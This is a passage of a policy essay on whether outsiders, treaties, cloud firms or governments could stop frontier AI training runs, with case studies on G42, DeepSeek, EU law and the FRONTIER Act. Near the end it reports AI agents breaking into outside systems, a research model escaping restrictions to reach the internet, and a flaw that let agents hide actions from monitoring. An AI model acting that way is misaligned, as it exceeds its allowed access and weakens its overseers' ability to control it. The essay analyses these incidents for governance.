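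States that refuse to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. The coalition could add sanctions and visa bans, and then use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. The draft also provides for "Protective Actions" after a dispute-settlement procedure, which should keep such actions to a minimum. It calls for gathering chips in declared places partly so that others could more easily disable them if a member kept breaking the rules. Sabotage would therefore again be the last resort, with a treaty to justify it. The coalition could accuse a member of breaking a promise, but not a state that never joined.

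Scher and colleagues extend enforcement to such states because they think a halt by the leading countries would not last otherwise. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty offers much less protection against violations by its two leading members. Its executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could block its own punishment. If China broke the rules, the United States would have to respond alone, by resuming its own training or doing something more dangerous. The agreement would therefore bind these two countries no more strongly than the bargain in the payoff table.

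Critics can add that a member could leave quickly, because the treaty keeps existing data centres running so that people can still use current AI models. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could pass the forbidden threshold in about seven hours and finish the run in 145 days. North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2002 was just as visible, and nobody stopped it from building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would be safer, since a state might then need a decade to rebuild. They chose the milder treaty because it costs less and is more likely to be accepted, and they are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce it would be enough.

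That willingness is the hardest thing for the plan to supply. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would make the United States give up its lead, and they say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would want one if they understood the danger. That understanding would change the numbers in the payoff table. A government that expects any superintelligence, including its own, to destroy it gains nothing by being the only one to continue, so it is no longer tempted to cheat.

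This answer is sound if leaders come to share the authors' view of the danger, but the treaty itself can't persuade them. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10% might still race if it expected to win in the other 90% of cases. Scher and colleagues propose starting with modest confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. A crisis could speed this up. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to an article in War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so bad relations alone don't rule out a deal.

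### Where Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

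The two governments went further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, setting up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

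The next exchange was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the September summit. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state agency, he wanted the exchange to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, China, where Trump was to meet Xi, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

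Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. News reports do not describe a separate formal session of the dialogue in November, though officials may have met without announcing it.

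None of these agreements covers training runs, and neither government has promised to limit a run, declare one in advance or let the other inspect one. The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions concerns how armed forces use finished models, a kind of rule that Vaynman and Volpe thought had better prospects than limits on the technology. But this promise was only spoken, and it is about as hard to verify as any rule could be.

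Both governments have given reason to doubt that they would agree to limit training. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and said he was proud that the United States led it. Berkowitz notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters. If he means it, he prefers the race to joint restraint, and better verification would not change his choice. Xi speaks more warmly of cooperation, but Beijing's specific complaint is about access to hardware. It opposed the American rules of 16 November on remote access to chips, while Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. A government that is still trying to catch up also has reason to distrust a freeze proposed by the country ahead of it.

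Xi and Trump are on friendlier terms than these disputes suggest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that China and the United States will draw up an action plan for what they call strategic stability. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip rules and political changes in Washington could test the truce. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, however, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest can also open the way to arms control.

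The incident channel could be useful even without a limit on training. If an American agency thought a Chinese project had crossed a red line, officials could at least ask about it before anyone considered sabotage. The two governments could also use the channel to announce very large training runs in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. That agreement didn't limit launches, but it made a test less likely to look like an attack. Notices of training runs would be harder to check than notices of missile launches, but each side could compare them with what it already saw at the other's largest sites.

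## Can a firm in a country that does not cooperate be stopped?

The United States and China can notify each other about their largest sites because each wants something from the other. A private firm in another country is not part of those talks, and its own government may refuse to restrain it. Whether outsiders can still stop the firm depends on what it needs from them and how soon it would be affected if they withheld it.

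| What the firm needs | Who can withhold it | When the firm would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exporting governments | At its next purchase |
| Rented computing | The cloud company, or a government that can give it orders | At once |
| Money | Investors, lenders and the governments that regulate them | When its cash runs out |
| Staff | The staff themselves, or governments that bar their citizens from the work | Over months |
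| Customers | Governments that control access to markets | After it finishes the model |
| Its host state's goodwill | The host state | At once |

An outsider who wants to end a training run that has already begun needs help from the cloud company or the host state, unless the firm is about to run out of money. The host state can also replace much of what outsiders withhold, for example by lending the firm money or buying its services. The UAE and China can both do that for their leading AI companies, but only China can also supply chips.

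### What G42 gave up for chips

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has plenty of money and political protection. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). But G42 needed American chips, and American officials disliked its ties to China. G42 owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and ran Huawei equipment. The officials feared that Beijing would gain access to American technology through G42.

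NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether Washington could trust Tahnoon. When American intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, Gannon hinted at them to Emirati officials so the officials could address them. In this case visibility gave Washington leverage, because the officials wanted something it could refuse.

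In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that "We cannot work with both sides". Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reports that by the following February the company had sold its holdings in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, under American pressure. G42 later said that it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and let Americans check its data centres and staff. NEWSru.co.il, which also summarises the Journal's investigation, adds that Gannon's critics in Washington thought he had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped his government overlook signs of remaining ties.

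In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, worked out in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* gives the main terms. G42 would stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, ask permission before sharing its technology with other governments or armed forces, and not use the technology for surveillance. Microsoft could audit how G42 used it. In return, G42 could use AI chips in Microsoft's data centre in the UAE but could not import any itself, so Microsoft kept control of the hardware.

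Washington then eased its restrictions in stages. In December 2024 it let Microsoft ship advanced chips to one of Microsoft's own sites in the UAE, under what GZERO Media (2024) calls extensive prohibitions. In November 2025 it let G42 buy chips directly. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* sets a limit equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and requires G42 to meet security and reporting conditions. According to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), G42's cloud unit, Core42, says its safeguards cover both physical diversion of chips and access to the systems that run on them.

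The limit ended in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or obtained a new approval. Other Emirati companies still need licences unless the Commerce Department approves them too.

Nobody seems to know what becoming an American company would involve for G42. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found export-control experts who had never seen such a condition and weren't sure whether to take it seriously. It might mean registering G42 in an American state, or selling a majority of it to American investors. The change would matter for stopping a run because an American court could give an American company orders about the chips it already has, while a supplier can only refuse G42 its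 next chips. G42 would also lose part of its business, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want computing beyond the reach of American law.

### How far the UAE's dependence goes

G42 is the best example for the view that watching a firm can lead to control over it. Outsiders noticed something they disliked, made demands and got much of what they asked for, even though the firm's host state backed it. But Washington asked G42 to change suppliers and accept checks, not to give up a model. The company gave up some equipment and shares and gained access to the world's best chips. Abandoning a valuable training run would have been a much bigger loss, and nobody has tested how G42 would respond to that demand.

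Each delivery also weakens the threat to withhold the next one. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, a GB300 equals roughly 2.5 H100s, so 35,000 GB300s would equal about 87,500 H100s. A developer with all of them could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from earlier examples in about 166 days. The licence-free period lasts 270 days. If Washington let it lapse, G42 could still use any chips it had installed by then.

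The UAE also has leverage. The July rule mentions the country's help in the war against Iran. Emirati forces carried out dozens of air strikes, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call the deal a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. EnterpriseAM reports that Emirati money supports several American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that G42's American shareholders would lobby for its chips.

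These benefits give the UAE a way to discourage a reaction, in Iklé's sense. American officials would have to weigh them before cutting G42 off, and might decide that stopping one training run wasn't worth risking them.

### The accusation against six Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The alleged method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It can transfer some of an expensive model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. The agencies said the companies had been doing this since at least late 2024, through large networks of fraudulent accounts, and "likely with Chinese government awareness".

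The agencies had fairly detailed information, some of it from the American developers. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic had accused three of the same companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic competes with these companies, so outsiders have reason to want its evidence checked.

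Beijing rejected the US accusations. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who credited China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop smearing the country. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

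The agencies' notice was an advisory, so it did not penalise the six companies. It told American developers to check customers' identities, watch for coordinated use and move suspected attackers to weaker models, though officials admitted this could affect honest customers. Twelve days later the US Treasury secretary announced that the US and China had set up their dialogue on AI. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* expected them to leave distillation for later meetings. Washington had made a similar accusation in April, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing, so this was the second time that year it had complained and then carried on with diplomacy.

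The two governments disagree about how much these companies need from abroad. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the American agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. If they are right, American developers could slow their Chinese competitors by denying access to those they can recognise. If Beijing is right, denying access would do little to slow them. The truth may differ from company to company. In either case, American companies can deny access without Beijing's consent, but this would not affect a run that is using answers the developer has already collected.

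### Sanctions and money

An American sanction may have slowed the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, but it did not stop the company's training runs. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which means that anyone sending it American goods or technology needs a licence. A year later Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and said that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Twenty months after the listing, American agencies still considered its work significant enough to include it among the six.

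Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also barred Americans from most investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. But the rule exempts ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares, and Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed on the stock market. Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing too.

Even a real shortage of money has mixed effects. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a company may postpone or scale back training when compute costs more than it can raise. But if investors want to see growth, the company has a reason to release products sooner. Financial pressure could therefore make a developer less careful before it forces the developer to stop.

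The United States could impose harsher sanctions that freeze a company's American assets and threaten its foreign banks with losing access to dollars. These would hurt a firm with customers around the world, but a firm that sells mostly in China could turn to Chinese banks and state investors, as Huawei did. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after American rules cut it off from TSMC's factories, but it survived and became China's leading designer of AI chips.

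Other countries have even less leverage over these companies through their staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. Other countries can try to hire these researchers, but can't recall them.

### Closing the European market

A government that cannot reach a developer may still control its access to some customers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and tell the provider to correct a breach, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

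The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act cover foreign companies that put models on the EU market, even if they give them away. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold. The Commission could then hear of a large run before it ends. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, along with systems used only for national security. The Commission cannot forbid a training run, though it can make the resulting model unprofitable to sell.

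How much that matters to the developer depends on what it earns elsewhere. Let *K* be the cost of a run, *V* the worldwide earnings from the finished model, and *e* the share of those earnings that comes from the EU. Even if the developer is certain to lose the EU market, it will drop a profitable run only when

(1 − *e*)*V* < *K*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a run costs €1 billion and the model would earn €1.5 billion. If a fifth of the earnings would come from the EU, the developer still expects €1.2 billion without access to that market and goes ahead. If the EU's share is 40%, it expects only €0.9 billion and would do better to comply or give up the run. A developer that doesn't sell in the EU has no earnings there to lose, so closing the market cannot change its decision. A government that wants a model for its armed forces may not expect any earnings.

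Fines add little in such cases. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which would add 1.5% to the cost of a €1 billion run. A company with no staff or property in the EU might also refuse to pay.

Published weights are a further problem because, as Zhao points out in The Indian Express, a developer has little ability to withdraw a model once other people have downloaded it. The Commission can still tell the developer to stop offering the weights, and websites that host them might remove their copies. European businesses that build products on the model must also obey European law, so the Commission could limit its open commercial use. But all of these measures would come after the training run had ended.

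### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy tried something similar in 2025 under older privacy law. On 28 January, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

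The chatbot had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Both companies do a lot of business in Italy, so the authority had more influence over them than over the chatbot's developer. But Italians could still download R1's weights or use copies that other companies ran. Microsoft had added R1 to its own cloud service the day before the order. This didn't defeat the authority's purpose, because a copy on Microsoft's servers need not send personal data to China, but it would have defeated an attempt to keep the model out of Italy.

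DeepSeek kept training, and published an improved V3 in March and an improved R1 in May. The episode shows that closing a market does little to disrupt a developer that gives its models away and earns most of its money elsewhere. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would have defied a request to stop training, because nobody in Italy had made one.

DeepSeek complied when Italy asked for less. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because it thought the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it can invent facts. DeepSeek promised better warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026. A warning costs little to add, so a company that hopes to have Italian customers one day may be willing to add one, but it would need far more Italian customers before it gave up a model.

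### When a cloud company can end a run

A developer that rents its chips can lose access to them in the middle of a run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use this by giving cloud companies duties like those of banks and airlines. Cloud companies would keep records on customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, check who they are and turn some of them away.

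A cloud company has its customers' billing details and basic data on how hard its hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to tell training from inference and to count the operations a job has used, without looking at the customer's code. Satellites cannot provide this information. The company would need to see the code and data to tell what the customer was training on or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. A customer might also disguise a training run as other work, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

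Suppose a law required cloud companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer could divide a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run among six companies, carrying a saved copy of the model from each to the next. Each company would count about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and report nothing. A regulator would notice only if the companies compared their records and the customer used the same name throughout.

A cloud company can end a run at once by closing the customer's account, if it controls the chips, recognises the job and has a legal reason to act. Microsoft did something similar in July 2025, when it suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that Russia's Rosneft partly owns. The EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara days earlier, but India had not joined them. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. Microsoft could act within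 days without India's cooperation, but its business in India gave Nayara a way to challenge the suspension.

A developer can lose less work in a cutoff if it keeps its own copy of the half-trained model. To resume training, it needs the weights and some extra numbers that the training program tracks, which together take up about 14 bytes per weight with common methods. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 14 terabytes, or about three hours of sending over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A developer that made a copy every day would lose at most a day of work. It would still need a new cluster, and few companies have 100,000 spare chips. The cutoff would therefore last only if the other large cloud companies also refused the developer. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to a place with looser rules.

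### The American rules on foreign customers

Heim and colleagues built on Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, including identity checks on all foreign customers. The rules were not yet final when President Trump revoked the order a year later. This removed the basis for the duty to report training runs, but the identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, which he left in place.

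The current rules are mainly export controls, including the November 2026 limits on selling chips to foreign data centres that plan to rent computing to Chinese companies. Commerce Department guidance from May 2025 also warns American companies that they may need a licence if they know their services will help a Chinese customer train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The rules proposed in 2024 would have required cloud companies to find this out, but the guidance applies only if they already know.

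Each time Washington uses this power, it gives foreign customers a reason to stop renting from American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for these companies to sell abroad, especially to governments. A developer that expects Washington to object to its plans can rent from a company in another country or buy its own chips.

### A firm with its own data centre

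Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to developers that own their data centres, so that nobody can escape them by calling the work internal. A government can impose those duties on companies under its own laws but not on a foreign company, which would in effect have to report itself to another country's regulator and then switch off its own machines.

DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia has nearly every feature that makes a training run hard for foreigners to stop. It would use Huawei's chips, get its electricity from Chinese power companies and be subject to Chinese courts. If DeepSeek trained a model there and published its weights, foreigners would have no account to close and no sales worth blocking. To stop the run, they would have to persuade the Chinese government to intervene or attack the site.

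Chinese companies are easier to stop where they use chips abroad. ByteDance and Tencent have had to keep most of their newly allowed H200s outside mainland China, where other governments control the power supply and the courts. An American official could ask the host government to stop a training run on those chips. Its leaders would face much the same choice as G42 did in 2023, and would probably decide based on whether they needed American chips more than Chinese customers.

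## Who inside a country can stop its national project?

A government can stop a training run in its own country without satellites or allies. It can send officials to the site, read the developer's records and have the utility cut the power. So *d* and *s* can both be close to 1, but *r*, the chance that somebody decides to act, may be very low if the government itself wants the model.

### Three arrangements

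A state can run a project itself, fund or rely on a firm that runs it, or merely regulate a private developer.

| Arrangement | Who can see a run | Who can halt it | Nearest examples, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state runs it | Officials in charge, and legislators with clearance | The head of government; a legislature that refuses the money | Genesis Mission (US); Peng Cheng Laboratory, China Telecom (China) |
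| The state funds or relies on a firm | The firm, and officials who deal with it as customers or investors | The firm, or the state if it is willing to lose the benefit | Suppliers to the US military's classified networks; Zhipu, Huawei |
| The state only regulates | The firm, and anyone the law makes it tell | The firm, or a regulator or court with the legal power | Most commercial AI developers in both countries |

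There is no public evidence that either government trains leading general-purpose models itself. The closest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. His order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), places the United States "in a race for global technology dominance". It directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' computers and data and use them to train scientific models. The department also plans to build a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, more than enough for the 145-day run in earlier examples.

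In China, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institute in Shenzhen, worked with Huawei in 2021 to train a language model with 200 billion weights. State-owned China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained one with a trillion weights on domestic chips. But China's best-known models come from private companies.

The second arrangement is more common. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to use their systems on its classified networks. Zhipu has taken money from several Chinese city governments. A firm can move from the third row of the table to the second by signing a contract, without any visible change at its data centre.

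The US and Chinese governments have both shown that they can act quickly against a private company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its new model, Fable 5, after reports that users could get around its safeguards. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. In November 2020 Chinese regulators suspended a share sale by the payments company Ant Group that would have raised more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Neither case involved a training run, but officials who can act this quickly could probably stop one.

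### What Congress could order

The United States has no federal law designed for halting a training run on safety grounds. The FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced on 23 July, would create one. The bill would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The secretary could renew the final order only after a fresh finding.

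Unless renewed, the two orders would stop a run for at most 135 days, after which the developer could continue from its last saved copy. A developer that ignored them would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or up to $1.35 billion for one violation lasting all 135 days. A very rich company might consider paying the fines, but deliberate violations would also be crimes.

The bill would let government officials see a lot but act only on large events, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* observes. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, any unauthorised access to its weights, and certain attempts by the model to deceive them, even if nobody had been hurt. Officials could order a halt only if there were a prospect of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

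Other members of Congress want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. A proposal by Representative Ted Lieu would let the homeland security secretary order AI systems shut down after certain catastrophic incidents.

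The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of such bills, since 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators with every member voting. The Democrats would therefore need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

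Even if one of these bills became law, the commerce secretary or the homeland security secretary might choose not to stop a run, because both work for the president. The new majorities can also demand information without the president's approval. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas on how the Department of War uses AI and deals with its developers.

Congress has the most power over projects that the state runs, because it can refuse to fund them. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Newspapers had publicised the programme, and members of both parties disliked it. But parts of the research continued at intelligence agencies under secret budgets, so Congress's decision made the remaining work harder to see.

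Courts are a weaker check on secret work. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a peace group wanted the US Navy to publish a study of the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a depot. The Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't determine whether the Navy had obeyed the law, because doing so would have revealed whether it planned to keep nuclear weapons there. A lawsuit to stop a classified training run could fail for the same reason.

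### National-security exclusions

Many AI laws leave out the projects that would worry a foreign government most. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", so the exclusion can cover a private contractor as well as an army. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to the civilian use if a company also sells a military system to hospitals. But the Act would give the European Commission no way to intervene if a defence ministry trained a model for itself and never put it on the market.

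China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar effect, but in a different way. They apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it publicly.

The American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Since an emergency order depends on that definition, the commerce secretary couldn't use one against lawful federal work. It is less clear whether the secretary could use one against a company that trained a model for the military in its own data centre. The company would still be a frontier developer, but its lawyers could argue that the risk came from lawful government activity.

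Several states have passed their own laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Trahan's summary also lists an Illinois law, SB 315. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives no state official the power to halt a run.

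State laws don't apply to a training run that the federal government carries out itself, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating federal activities unless Congress consents. Illinois regulators would have no control over a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, even though the lab is in Illinois. A company that sells to the Pentagon still has to follow state law in its ordinary business, so California may learn a good deal about the company's commercial models but nothing about a version it trains for a classified programme.

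The administration has tried to limit even these laws. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding such duties. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

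### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, it was the developers themselves who stopped training runs. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

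OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, by the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)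 shows that OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October.

No published account mentions a government order behind any of these pauses. The companies decided what to stop and when to start again. Outsiders learned about the break-ins from a victim and from the developers, and about the pauses only from the developers. For 22 days the public didn't know that one of the world's leading AI companies had resumed training its best models. The company's data centres were serving customers throughout, so satellite images would have done little to reveal the training.

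OpenAI let two outside safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and they had no authority to keep training switched off until they had done so.

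These pauses show that a developer can interrupt its work within days and resume it without much harm. They're weaker evidence about a national project. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it had to consider its customers, possible lawsuits and its reputation. A defence ministry might not pause if its agents broke into a foreign network, because it could consider the break-in a success.

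### Requests to slow down

Some of the people developing AI wanted the government to be more involved. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

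Embedded evaluators would make training runs much more visible, since they could see what a run was for while it was under way. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave. Stopping a run is harder for companies to do on their own, partly because competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. The government appoints no common auditor and the accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The heads of Microsoft and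 AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a training run.

Five days later Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton can see more secret information about AI than almost anyone, but he also leads agencies that want to use AI and works for a president who has promised not to slow it down.

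### The administration's case and its critics

Trump's officials believe that American companies lead in AI because the government has left them alone. His order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the lead to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) lists national security and "global AI dominance" among its aims. A halt ordered in Washington would bind only developers within its reach, so a long one could give away the American lead of about seven months over Chinese models and leave the United States with less influence over how anyone uses the technology.

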